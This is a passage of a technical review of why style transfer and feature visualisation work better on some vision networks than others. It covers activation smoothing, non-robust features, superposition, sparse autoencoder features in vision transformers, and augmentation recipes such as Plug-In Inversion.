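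Such growth is enough to lower the entropy, because softmax is sensitive to scale. If one of 1,000 activations is 10 and the others are 0, their normalised entropy is about 0.07. Dividing them all by ten raises it to almost 1, although the strongest activation dominates as much as before. Wang and colleagues' entropy curves therefore cannot distinguish a general increase in scale from domination by a few channels.

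Changing the architecture would test the explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues tried adding the shortcut before the ReLU, so that the sum includes negative numbers too, but abandoned the idea when their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 76% to 62%. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced a better design, which moves normalisation and ReLU to the start of each branch and leaves the sum untouched. This lowered the error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 6.61% to 6.37%. Style transfer on such a network would test the explanation without losing accuracy.

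### Activation smoothing

Wang and colleagues' remedy changes only the loss. They apply a softmax to all the activations of a layer before computing the content and style losses. They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk by asking people which of two images more closely resembled a given style image. They also used a trained VGG to compute the style loss of the finished images, a measure they admit favours VGG.

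| Network | Style loss, standard | Style loss, smoothed | People preferring smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained | 38,000 | 23,000 | 83.0% |
| Inception-v3, trained | 63,000 | 40,000 | 65.3% |
| VGG-19, trained | 25,000 | 24,000 | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50, random | 1,800,000 | 34,000 | 84.3% |
| Inception-v3, random | 1,300,000 | 79,000 | 89.3% |
| VGG-19, random | 39,000 | 37,000 | 55.7% |

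Smoothing clearly helped the ResNet, and people preferred the smoothed trained ResNet to the standard trained VGG two times out of three. For VGG, the preferences are within the margin of error of an even split. The problem also depends heavily on training. The ResNet's loss was 46 times the VGG's with random weights, but only 1.5 times with trained weights. The experiments on removing residual connections used random weights, where the damage is greatest.

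It is less clear why smoothing works. A softmax makes the activations add up to 1, but it does not flatten a strong peak relative to its neighbours. For example, the ratio between activations of 10 and 5 goes from 2 to 1 before a softmax to 148 to 1 after it. The entropy does rise after smoothing, but if it is calculated as before, the rise is almost inevitable, because a second softmax over thousands of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 always gives an entropy near the maximum.

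Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying the activations by a small constant also works. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results on a ResNet from a softmax, two other squashing functions and a constant of 0.001. A constant cannot reduce domination. If it applies to every layer, it multiplies the style loss by its fourth power and the content loss by its square, so the ranking of images on each loss stays the same. It does change the balance between the two losses and the size of the numbers the optimiser handles, which may explain some of the improvement. The softmax probably does something more, since it also gave more varied patterns in texture synthesis, where there is no content loss.

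### The rival explanation: non-robust features

Two years earlier, Nakano's *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (2019) had proposed a different cause. Classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People cannot see these patterns, so an image that matches them will look wrong. Nakano noticed that VGG was much worse than other architectures at picking up the non-robust features of a ResNet-50, and suggested this might be why its style transfers look right.

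Nakano replaced the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one and kept the rest of the code the same. For each image, Nakano searched a small grid of settings and picked each network's best output by hand. The adversarially trained ResNet did much better than the ordinary one and at first glance matched VGG-19, though its images were slightly noisier. It also left severe artefacts in textures grown from random noise. Nakano suspected that strides or max pooling caused these artefacts and thought they were a separate problem.

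Nakano did not regard the case as closed. AlexNet resists adversarial changes better than VGG does, yet it had a reputation for poor style transfer. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose work on non-robust features had prompted the experiment, answered this objection in a reply to Nakano. In their tests AlexNet did work, provided that the style loss used its early layers. They also found that the content loss could come from an ordinary ResNet without harm, so only the layers in the style loss mattered. For a layer $f$, they measured

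$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \lVert f(x') - f(x_1)\rVert_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\big[\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert_2\big]}$$

where $x'$ is any image very close to $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two images from the dataset. A low value means that a tiny change to an image moves the layer's output only a little, compared with the usual distance between two images. The first four layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust by this measure as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When Ilyas and colleagues used a single layer for the style loss, the robust layers worked and the others failed. In VGG the late layers failed, although Wang and colleagues describe VGG's activations as roughly uniform at every depth.

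Wang and colleagues answer Nakano by pointing out that VGG works for style transfer even with random weights. A random network has learned no features, robust or otherwise, so its success must come from the architecture. *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?* (Du, 2020) gives stronger evidence for this. An earlier "random" VGG had used whichever of several random sets of weights best reconstructed the target image. Du drew the weights of VGG-19 purely at random, and the network still worked almost as well as the trained one, provided the weights had a suitable range.

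This is a good answer to the claim that VGG owes its success to what it learned. But it doesn't rule out robustness in the sense of $R(f)$, which can also be measured for random layers and which an architecture could improve without training. The adversarially trained ResNet is an equally serious problem for the explanation based on residual connections, because it has the same connections as the ordinary ResNet but transfers style well. Residual connections are therefore not enough to make a trained network fail. Adversarial training might also even out the activations, in which case both explanations would hold. Measuring the activation entropy of Nakano's two ResNets would show whether it does.

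### GoogLeNet and the Fourier parameterisation

GoogLeNet complicates both accounts. It has no residual connections, but *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reported poor style transfer with it until the optimiser worked on weighted Fourier coefficients. Residual connections are therefore not necessary for failure either. Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, is further evidence of this. Wang and colleagues count it among the networks with shortcuts, but it concatenates its parallel branches instead of adding them to the input. In their tests, its style loss was still almost as bad as the ResNet's with random weights, and worse with trained ones.

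Nakano thought the random transformations in the GoogLeNet experiment might have helped by destroying non-robust features. The accompanying code suggests that they were not enough on their own. The optimiser still struggled with the transformations on when it adjusted pixels directly, so the Fourier form also helped. The code also compares Gram matrices by absolute instead of squared differences, which gives large entries less influence. This may have helped too, since Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from activation peaks to the squared error.

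The article lists three possible reasons for VGG's advantage: its large size preserves information that other networks discard, it shrinks the grid less aggressively, and other networks' gradients have checkerboard patterns. It gives the checkerboard patterns as the suspected cause. The improvement from optimising in Fourier form is consistent with this, but the Fourier form would also help with most other obstacles.

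### From a Gram loss to a single channel

A Gram loss depends on every pair of channels in a layer, while feature visualisation usually maximises a single channel. If the objective is the average of channel $c$, its derivative with respect to every other channel in that layer is zero, so even a channel a hundred times stronger has no effect on it. The scale of channel $c$ hardly matters either, because Adam adjusts the step size to the gradient. The main harm Wang and colleagues describe therefore disappears at the layer being visualised.

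A side experiment in the same paper supports this. It reconstructed photographs by matching a ResNet's activations directly, without Gram matrices, and smoothing the activations raised the similarity to the original only from 27.9 to 28.3 decibels. Uneven activations seem to be a much smaller obstacle when the loss does not multiply channels together.

Strong channels can still dominate the DeepDream objective, which covers a whole layer. They could also influence a class logit, which combines every channel of the last layer, or a deep channel, which depends on earlier layers where a few channels may dominate. Training can compensate for that influence by giving strong channels small weights, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

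A softmax across the layer would be a poor remedy because it would make channel $c$ compete with all the others. The optimiser could then raise the objective by suppressing those channels, just as it can raise a class probability by suppressing the other classes.

Results from random networks are also a poor guide to feature visualisation. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) found that even a single layer of random filters is enough for good textures. Style transfer can therefore succeed without learned features, whereas visualising a random channel can't reveal any. The closest link between the two fields is Chris Olah's remark to Nakano, in conversation, that feature visualisation works well on VGG without the usual regularisers. If so, VGG is an exception in both fields. But Mahendran and Vedaldi's class images from VGG-16 were fragmented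 even with regularisers.

### Block sum or branch

Residual connections also change what there is to visualise. At the end of a block, the same channel number refers to three quantities: the block's input, the branch output that the block adds to it, and the sum that later blocks receive.

Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, compared channels across the blocks of a ResNet-50, using the nine photographs that activated each channel most instead of optimised images. Within a stage, a channel tended to keep its meaning and become more selective. For channel 1660 in the last stage, one of the top nine photographs showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six did after the second, and all nine did after the third. The second block's residual branch seemed to detect bicycles with two seats, and the third's seemed to detect spokes. Chu and colleagues selected this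 channel as a striking example, but four randomly chosen channels in the same stage also became more selective, some only slightly.

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, made optimised images for all three quantities and compared their effect on the sum. If $x_I$ is the image optimised for the input, $x_B$ the image optimised for the branch and $O$ the activation of the sum, the ratio is

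$$M = \frac{O(x_I)}{O(x_B)}$$

A high ratio means the old feature passes through the block almost unchanged, a low ratio means the branch replaces it, and a ratio near 1 means the sum responds to both. The branch mostly replaced the input in blocks that shrink the grid, and it replaced the input in every channel of the last block. The other blocks were more mixed. Images that maximised the input often made the branch's output negative, so a branch can also subtract a feature. An image that maximises the branch won't show this subtraction directly.

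The ReLU after the residual sum gives no gradient when the sum is negative, so Longon maximised the value before the ReLU.

In some channels, the input and the branch detect the same pattern at different sizes. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found this in about 18% of the channels in each of two middle blocks. For instance, the input responded more strongly to a small version of a spotted texture or a cylinder, the branch responded more strongly to a larger one, and the sum responded about equally to both. The test used only optimised images, and disabling these channels had only a small extra effect on the recognition of enlarged photographs. Still, it shows how an image optimised for the sum can mislead, because the image may show the pattern at only one of the sizes the channel responds to.

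## Choosing what to visualise in a transformer

A transformer block offers more possible targets than a ResNet block. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each token's query with every token's key to set weights, then uses them to mix the values. The feed-forward layer that follows has an input, a wide hidden layer and an output, and residual sums carry the results to later layers. A researcher can maximise any single number in these vectors, but only some give readable pictures.

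### Feed-forward units and attention units

Ghiasi and colleagues first visualised the queries, keys and values of a ViT, but got high-frequency noise that looked the same in deep layers as in early ones. They then maximised units in the hidden layer of the feed-forward network, measured after its non-linear function (GELU, a smoothed ReLU), and got readable images. They used the same visualisation technique both times, so the difference must come from the units.

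The objective adds up one channel over all patches. If $A_{l,p,i}$ is entry $i$ of the vector for patch $p$ at layer $l$, the optimiser maximises

$$a(x) = \sum_p A_{l,p,i}(x)$$

In ViT-B/16 the sum has 196 terms, one for each patch. Maximising this sum is the transformer's version of the channel objective, so it also tends to fill the image with copies of one pattern.

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the result to layer width. In ViT-B/16, the queries, keys and values each have 768 numbers per token, while the hidden layer has 3,072. They suggest that the network packs too many concepts into the narrow vectors, so each number responds to several of them. The wide layer, on this account, has room to keep concepts apart. They also visualised the inputs to the attention layers, which are also 768 numbers wide. These images were roughly readable in early layers but not in deep ones, which they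 attribute to early layers having fewer concepts to store.

### Superposition

This kind of packing is called superposition. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on visualising features in language models, describes it as storing more features than there are dimensions. The features are directions in activation space that are not at right angles to each other and do not line up with individual neurons.

Two neurons are enough for an example. Suppose that they have to represent three concepts, with feathers as the direction (0.87, 0.5), wheels as (−0.87, 0.5) and lettering as (0, −1). These directions are 120 degrees apart. If an image contains feathers, wheels and lettering with strengths $f$, $w$ and $t$ between 0 and 1, the second neuron's activation is

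$$0.5f + 0.5w - t$$

The second neuron's activation is highest when feathers and wheels are both at full strength and there is no lettering, so an image optimised for it mixes feathers with wheels. The first neuron's image shows only feathers, and neither image shows lettering. The arrangement still works for the network as long as the three concepts rarely occur together.

However, narrow layers alone cannot explain the noise. The middle blocks of GoogLeNet have only 512 or 528 channels, yet their images are among the clearest made. The 3,072 hidden values of a ViT are also computed from only 768 numbers, so they contain no information that those numbers lack. The hidden layer only projects that information onto more directions and applies a non-linear function to each projection.

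The non-linear function suggests another explanation. Within one attention head, the network uses a query $q$ and a key $k$ only through their product. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(qM)\,(kM^{-\top})^\top = q\,M M^{-1} k^\top = q\,k^\top$$

The network could mix the channels of its queries in almost any way, undo the mixing in its keys, and behave exactly as before. The same holds for the values and the output matrix that follows them. A single key channel is therefore a more or less arbitrary axis, and its visualisation could be unreadable even if the layer stored very few concepts. The channels of the MLP's hidden layer can't be mixed this freely because the GELU acts on each one separately, which favours aligning concepts with individual channels during training.

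Ghiasi and colleagues did not test their hypothesis, but two experiments could. The first is to train several ViTs that differ only in the width of the hidden layer, say 768, 1,536 and 3,072. The images should get worse as the layer gets narrower if packing is the problem, but width should make little difference if the problem is arbitrary axes. The second is to look for better axes in the queries and keys. If 768 new axes at right angles to one another gave readable images, that would mean the original axes were badly placed. If it took thousands of overlapping directions, that would be evidence of superposition.

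### Which token to read

The objective also has to specify which tokens to use. It can sum over all patches, use one patch, or use the CLS token, from which ViT-B/16 predicts the class. Ghiasi and colleagues showed how much this choice matters in two experiments on ViT-B/16.

In the first experiment, the researchers left the CLS token out of blocks 1 to 11, so the patches attended only to one another. Before the last block, they inserted a CLS token computed without any image patches, which made it identical for every image. In the second experiment, they applied the classification layer, which was trained on the CLS token, to each patch token in turn. They retrained nothing in either experiment.

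| How the network classifies | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normally, from the CLS token | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS token isolated until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| From a single patch token, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| From the single patch token that does best | 80.16% | 95.65% |

Accuracy falls by only 5.6 percentage points when the CLS token is isolated, although the network was not trained this way. Most of the useful information must therefore reach the CLS token in the last block. This makes the token a poor target for feature visualisation in earlier layers, because an image could accurately show what a CLS channel responds to even if that feature hardly affects the prediction.

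The patch results show that the last block also spreads information about the whole image to every patch. Ghiasi and colleagues compare this to the average pooling at the end of a convolutional network. One last-layer channel that responds to shopping carts is active almost evenly across the photograph, including where there is no cart.

Channels in the layers before the last stay mostly local, even though attention lets every patch influence every other from the first block on. For each channel, Ghiasi and colleagues took the photographs that activated it most and blacked out all the patches where it was inactive. They then blacked out a growing share of the active patches. In every layer but the last, the remaining activity fell roughly in proportion to the number of patches removed, so a patch's activation in these layers depends mainly on that patch's content, not on the other active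 patches.

The mixing in the last block does not occur in all ViTs. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on single tokens from several models. For DINOv2-G, a large model trained without labels, accuracy was 81.56% with the CLS token but 50.04% with an ordinary patch token. The patch-token result is far below the 75.75% that Ghiasi and colleagues got from ViT-B/16 without training a new classifier. DINOv2 is trained partly to predict the content of masked patches, which favours patch tokens that keep local information. The choice of token in the last layer therefore matters more for DINOv2 than for a ViT trained only to classify.

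### Outlier tokens and registers

Some patch tokens stop representing their patch. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues reported that large ViTs contain a few tokens whose vectors are much longer than the rest. These outliers tend to appear where neighbouring patches look alike, such as in plain backgrounds. They proposed that the network reuses these redundant tokens to store information about the whole image. Adding registers, which are extra input tokens with no image content, gives the network another place to store this information.

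Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the tests and confirmed the main findings for DINOv2-G. A classifier predicted a token's position in the image with 45.48% accuracy from ordinary tokens and 7.60% from outliers. Accuracy in predicting the image's class was higher from outliers (68.33%) than from ordinary tokens (50.04%). Adding registers removed the artefacts from the model's attention maps and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 86.90% to 87.29%.

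Other parts of the account were less well supported. Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers to models with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in smaller models, including the base-sized OpenCLIP, though not in DINOv2-B. In DINOv2-L, some patches received far too much attention even though their vectors were not unusually long. Swin and PVT, two transformers that shrink their grid as convolutional networks do, also had outliers, but these held different kinds of information. The cause of outliers is still unknown.

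Baxevanakis and colleagues studied attention maps and token lengths rather than optimised images, so their results do not establish that outliers affect feature visualisation. An effect is plausible for objectives that sum over patches. If a channel has the value 50 at four outlier tokens and 1 at the other 192, the outliers contribute 200 of the total of 392. The optimiser could then increase this total by creating plain areas where outliers form, whatever the channel normally responds to.

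The units that Ghiasi and colleagues chose should be less exposed to this problem. In ViT-B/16, a normalisation step rescales every token before it enters the feed-forward layer, so the token's original length does not affect the hidden units, though its direction still does and may also be unusual. DINOv2 exists in versions with and without registers, so comparing images from a large sample of units in both would be a fairly direct test.

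### From neurons to directions

If concepts do not line up with neurons, the optimiser can maximise a direction instead. Let $h_p(x)$ be the vector for patch $p$ and $w$ a vector of weights. The objective becomes

$$a(x) = \sum_p w \cdot h_p(x)$$

A single neuron is the special case of a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, because the gradient for a direction is the weighted sum of the gradients for the neurons.

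In the two-neuron example, the direction for feathers has the weights 0.87 and 0.5. At each step, the optimiser adds 0.87 times the first neuron's gradient to 0.5 times the second's. In terms of the three concepts, the objective is now

$$f - 0.5w - 0.5t$$

The best image shows feathers at full strength, with no wheels or lettering. Weighting the two neurons by 0 and −1 gives an image of lettering, which neither neuron could produce alone. The right directions therefore give three clean images from two neurons.

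Finding the right directions to visualise is the hard part. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies the neurons that contribute to a prediction and maximises their unweighted sum. This shows what the group responds to, but it cannot separate concepts that share neurons.

CRAFT finds directions by non-negative matrix factorisation. It puts the activations for many image samples in a matrix $A$, with one row per sample, and approximates it as

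$$A \approx UV$$

where neither $U$ nor $V$ has negative entries. Each row of $V$ is a direction, called a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one sample. Because concepts can only add up and never cancel, they tend to correspond to parts of what the samples show. The method suits ResNets, whose activations after a ReLU are never negative. The tokens of a ViT contain many negative numbers, so they would need some adjustment first.

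*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes images for CRAFT concepts from a ResNet-50, two for each of five classes. MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues that fixes the strength of each frequency, optimised each image to make its activations match the concept. Matching is stricter than maximising the weighted sum, which rewards large activations as well as the right direction. With the feather weights, for example, activations of (10, 20) score 18.7, while activations of (8.7, 5), which point exactly in the feather direction, score only about 10.

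### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions by compressing activations into a short list of features. In a common version, it turns an activation vector $h$ into feature values $z$ and back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. There are many more features than dimensions, but only $k$ can be active at a time, so training favours features that each explain a lot on their own. To visualise feature $i$, the optimiser maximises $z_i$, which depends on row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The feature has no gradient while TopK sets it to zero, which is likely while the image is random noise. Maximising the value before TopK avoids this problem, as Longon did with the value before the ReLU in a ResNet.

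A transcoder is a variant of the SAE for the feed-forward layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the feed-forward layer's input and predicts its output. A transcoder is therefore a feed-forward layer with a much wider hidden layer, most of which is inactive for any given token. It extends the idea of Ghiasi and colleagues, who got better images by moving from 768 units to 3,072.

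An image for a learned feature is informative about the network only if the SAE or transcoder is a good copy of what it replaces. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this by replacing all twelve feed-forward layers of a CLIP model, which had learned to match images with captions, with such copies. On a set of icons, accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, and the most likely class stayed the same for 90.2% of the images. Chatzoudis (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used transcoders that draw on the features of all preceding layers. Accuracy held up in two CLIP models and in some cases improved. But an improvement also shows that the copy differs from the original, because a perfect copy would make the same mistakes. All these tests used real images, and an optimiser may well find images on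 which the copy and the original disagree.

### Are learned features easier to understand than neurons?

Evidence from real photographs fairly clearly favours SAE features over raw neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared the two throughout a ViT. Raters saw the photographs and patches that activated each unit most, without knowing which kind of unit it was, and judged whether they could interpret it. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features clearly higher in every layer. These features came from the narrow residual stream, not from the hidden layer, so a narrow layer can contain understandable concepts even though its individual channels are a poor guide to them.

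*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests units without human raters. WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree, places the ImageNet classes in broader groups such as whales or woodwind instruments. The researchers counted the units of DINOv2's class token that responded to almost all the classes in one such group and to no others. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE features and none among the 61,440 original dimensions, where the same rate would have given about 60. However, the test favours units that are inactive most of the time, and SAEs learn to produce such units.

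Comparisons that use generated images are fewer and less direct. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) optimised images for raw channels and SAE features in the same layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. One raw channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. One SAE feature gave human figures, and another gave strokes along one diagonal. The dataset images that most strongly activated the second feature shared the same diagonal composition, but no object or texture. However, the researchers judged the images by eye and tuned the regularisation separately for the two kinds of unit. Both kinds also produced noise unless the optimiser started from an image that the generator had made with the same unit artificially strengthened.

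Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, made images for 100 random neurons and 100 random transcoder features of a DINOv3 model, using a diffusion model to keep the images natural. The language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly four images for the same unit showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the features, 74% scored at least 3, compared with only 28% of the neurons. This is the best controlled of the comparisons because both sets of images were made the same way. However, the network was convolutional, not a transformer, and a language model's ratings may not match those of human viewers.

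In the same study, ordinary optimisation still worked poorly with a better choice of unit. Zhou and colleagues made images for the same features without the diffusion model, and four human raters gave them an average score of only 1.92. The researchers call this baseline MACO but describe it as optimising pixels directly, which is not how MACO works, so the real method may deserve a higher score.

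### Images for the SAE features of ViTs

The most direct attempt on ViTs is by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE with 6,144 features on the last layers of three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from captions) and a ViT trained on ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature $k$ has to mean the same in all three, because the features computed from one model must reconstruct the activations of the others. The researchers then used MACO to optimise a separate image for each model:

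$$x^{(i)}_\star = \arg\max_x \; Z^{(i)}_k(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $Z^{(i)}_k$ is the value of feature $k$ in model $i$. The images were readable for features such as curves, crosses and keypads. Some images for a "brown grass" feature also contained birds, so at least that feature was not as pure as its label. Thasarathan and colleagues show selected examples and did not make images for neurons of the same models, so the study does not reveal how much the SAE contributed and how much came from MACO.

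*SALVE* visualises SAE features in an easier setting, a ResNet-18 with only ten classes. The image for its "golf ball" feature shows the ball's dimpled texture. The SAE works on the network's final pooled activations, where a single feature tends to dominate each class, so the image is close to what visualising the class logit would produce. For ViT-B/16, the paper instead interprets its features using saliency maps of real photographs.

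Unlike a neuron, an SAE feature also depends on how the SAE was trained. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the universal SAE with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 38% of the universal features had a close counterpart in the separate SAE for the ImageNet ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They see the remaining features as concepts that separate training misses. Whatever the reason, two researchers could visualise quite different sets of features from the same layer. Even the separate SAEs explained only about 80% of the variance in DINOv2's activations and about 70% in the other two models, so visualising their features leaves out the rest.

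Some features do not suit the usual objective. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early feature that detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the patch grid. Random shifts, which are part of almost every recipe, would disrupt this alignment. Other features respond to a particular row, column or patch position. The optimiser can change the content of the image but not the position of a patch, so the resulting image may show arbitrary content.

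The results also depend on how the objective combines positions. Zhou and colleagues found that maximising a feature only at its strongest position was unstable, so they gave that position a weight of 0.3 and the average of the positive activations over all positions a weight of 0.7. This also reduced repetitive textures.

### Where a feature fires and what causes it

Researchers often interpret an SAE feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. In a ViT this can mislead, because attention may have brought the relevant information from other patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature called "despair". In one image it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image activated it. According to the paper, the feature fires only when spilled pills appear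 together with a frowning face.

Han and colleagues' method, CaFE, works backwards from a feature's activation at one token, through the SAE and the transformer, to score how much each image patch contributed to that activation. To check the scores, they started with a blank image and inserted the original patches one by one, highest score first. The feature's activation recovered much faster than when they inserted the most active patches first. The test is somewhat artificial because an almost blank image is unlike CLIP's training images, but this applies to both orderings.

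Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of every layer by hand and found that the most active patches usually matched the patches that caused the activation. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14%, in layer 22 of 24. The few mismatches before layer 9 were all features of the CLS token, which does not correspond to any location in the image. This fits the finding of Ghiasi and colleagues that channels stay mostly local until late in the network, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of unit.

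Optimised images have an advantage here over crops from photographs. A crop around the most active patch would show only a piece of floor for the "despair" feature. During optimisation, the gradient flows back through attention to every patch that can raise the activation, so the optimiser can draw the pills and the face wherever they help. The pattern can therefore extend beyond the single patch used in the objective, and cropping the finished image to that patch could remove the content that activates the feature.

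## Augmentation, multiple resolutions and adversarial training

Even a well-chosen unit can give a noisy image, because fine patterns are often the easiest way to raise its activation. Several methods try to stop the optimiser from relying on such patterns. Some randomly alter the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive the alterations keep growing. Others build up the broad layout before the detail, and still others train the network until faint patterns hardly affect it.

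### Plug-In Inversion

Random shifts alone are not enough to stop fine textures. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) added random colour changes in *Plug-In Inversion*. They wanted to make class images for any network with the same settings. The older penalties don't allow this, because their best weights vary widely between networks.

ColorShift, their new augmentation, draws a random factor $\sigma$ and a random offset $\mu$ for each colour channel and computes

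$$\mathrm{ColorShift}(x) = \sigma x - \mu, \qquad \mu \sim U(-1, 1), \quad \sigma \sim e^{U(-1, 1)}$$

The factor lies between 0.37 and 2.72. Red, green and blue get separate factors, so the contrast in one channel relative to another can change by a factor of up to 7.4. A texture that depends on an exact colour balance will therefore fail on most of the altered copies, while the outline of a bird will usually remain intact. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that unnatural colours force the optimiser to find meaningful content, because realistic colours alone no longer produce a high score.

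They tested this on the class "ATM". Without ColorShift, a low weight on total variation left noise in the image and a high weight blurred it. With ColorShift, the weight hardly mattered and could even be zero. However, the network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is easier to visualise than an ordinary one. ColorShift also gives the finished images strange colours, so they don't reliably show which colours a network responds to.

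At each step, the method shifts the image once, makes up to $N = 32$ recoloured copies $x_n$ and minimises their average loss for class $c$:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_c(x_n)$$

The optimiser can raise a class probability by suppressing other classes, but here it would have to do so in every recoloured copy, which should be harder. Using more copies helped only slightly, and one or two already gave satisfactory images. The colours change throughout the optimisation, so even one copy per step exposes the image to many recolourings.

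The other two ingredients, zoom and centering, control the layout. Zoom starts the optimisation on a small image and enlarges it in stages, while centering starts it in the middle of the frame and works outwards. For a final size of 224 pixels, the first stage enlarges a 28-pixel square of noise to 42 pixels and surrounds it with fresh noise to make 56. The seventh and last stage goes from 196 to 210 pixels and pads to 224. Each stage takes 400 steps. Without zoom, the bird in an image for the class "jay" was split at the edges, and without centering, pieces of a border terrier were scattered towards the sides.

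Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the settings on an ordinary ResNet-50 and then used them unchanged on dozens of convolutional networks, ViTs and other patch-based networks. They also made one image per ImageNet class from a ViT-B/32 and had other networks classify the images. On average, the other networks recognised 77.0% of them, compared with 35.2% for images made with the older penalties on pixel size and total variation. For ResMLP, a patch-based network without attention, the two methods were about equal, at 49.2% and 51.3%.

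The ViT result shows that the images don't just exploit quirks of one network, but people still might not recognise them, because networks trained on the same photographs may share patterns that people cannot see. The result is also consistent with the claim by Fel and colleagues that the usual transformations are not enough, however many are used. ColorShift is not one of them, and zoom and centering restrict where and when the optimiser can add detail.

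### The recipe for Vision Transformers

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues adapted the method from whole classes to single features. They kept the shifts, ColorShift and the averaging over copies, brought back a small penalty on total variation, and added random noise. With $T_k$ for the combined augmentation of copy $k$ and the channel activations $A_{l,p,i}$ summed over patches as before, the optimiser looks for

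$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8} \Big[ \sum_p A_{l,p,i}(T_k(x)) - \lambda\, TV(T_k(x)) \Big], \qquad T(x) = GS(CS(\mathrm{Jitter}(x)))$$

$$CS(x) = \sigma x + \mu, \qquad GS(x) = x + \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but that would reward roughness. Its name for $GS$, "Gaussian smoothing", is also confusing, since the step adds noise to every colour value and blurs nothing. What it smooths is the activation, viewed as a function of the image. Suppose that the activation rises and falls like a cosine as the image moves in some direction, with one full cycle every $w$ units of distance. Averaging over the noise multiplies the height of this ripple by

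$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 / w^2}$$

At $s = 0.5$, a ripple with a cycle of 1 keeps less than 1% of its height, while one with a cycle of 10 keeps 95%. Tiny, exact changes to the image therefore no longer help the optimiser, but larger changes help almost as much as before.

| Step | What it changes | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Shifts the whole image by up to 32 pixels each way | Patterns aligned with the pixel or patch grid |
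| ColorShift | Rescales and offsets each colour channel | Patterns that need exact colours or contrast |
| Gaussian noise | Changes every colour value separately | Faint patterns that need exact pixel values |

The noise level falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 over 400 steps. Only strong patterns can grow early on, and detail follows later. By the end, the noise no longer blocks faint patterns, but the learning rate also falls to zero, so the optimiser has little chance to add them.

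Ghiasi and colleagues ran the recipe on 38 transformer models from seven families: ViT, DeiT, CoaT, ConViT, PiT, Swin and Twins. Each visualisation took at most 90 seconds on one graphics card. They present the results as galleries without scores, so the evidence is broad but cannot be used to estimate how often the method fails. Augmentation does not make up for a poor choice of unit, as the noisy visualisations of queries, keys and values showed.

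### Adding up components of different sizes

Direct Ascent Synthesis changes how the optimiser represents the image. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, applied it to CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The user writes a prompt, and the optimiser looks for an image whose vector points the same way as the prompt's. In effect, the text selects a direction in CLIP's output. The image is a sum of components $P_r$, each a small image of $r$ by $r$ pixels enlarged to full size:

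$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The components range in size from 1×1 to 224×224, and the optimiser adjusts them all at once. The tanh keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

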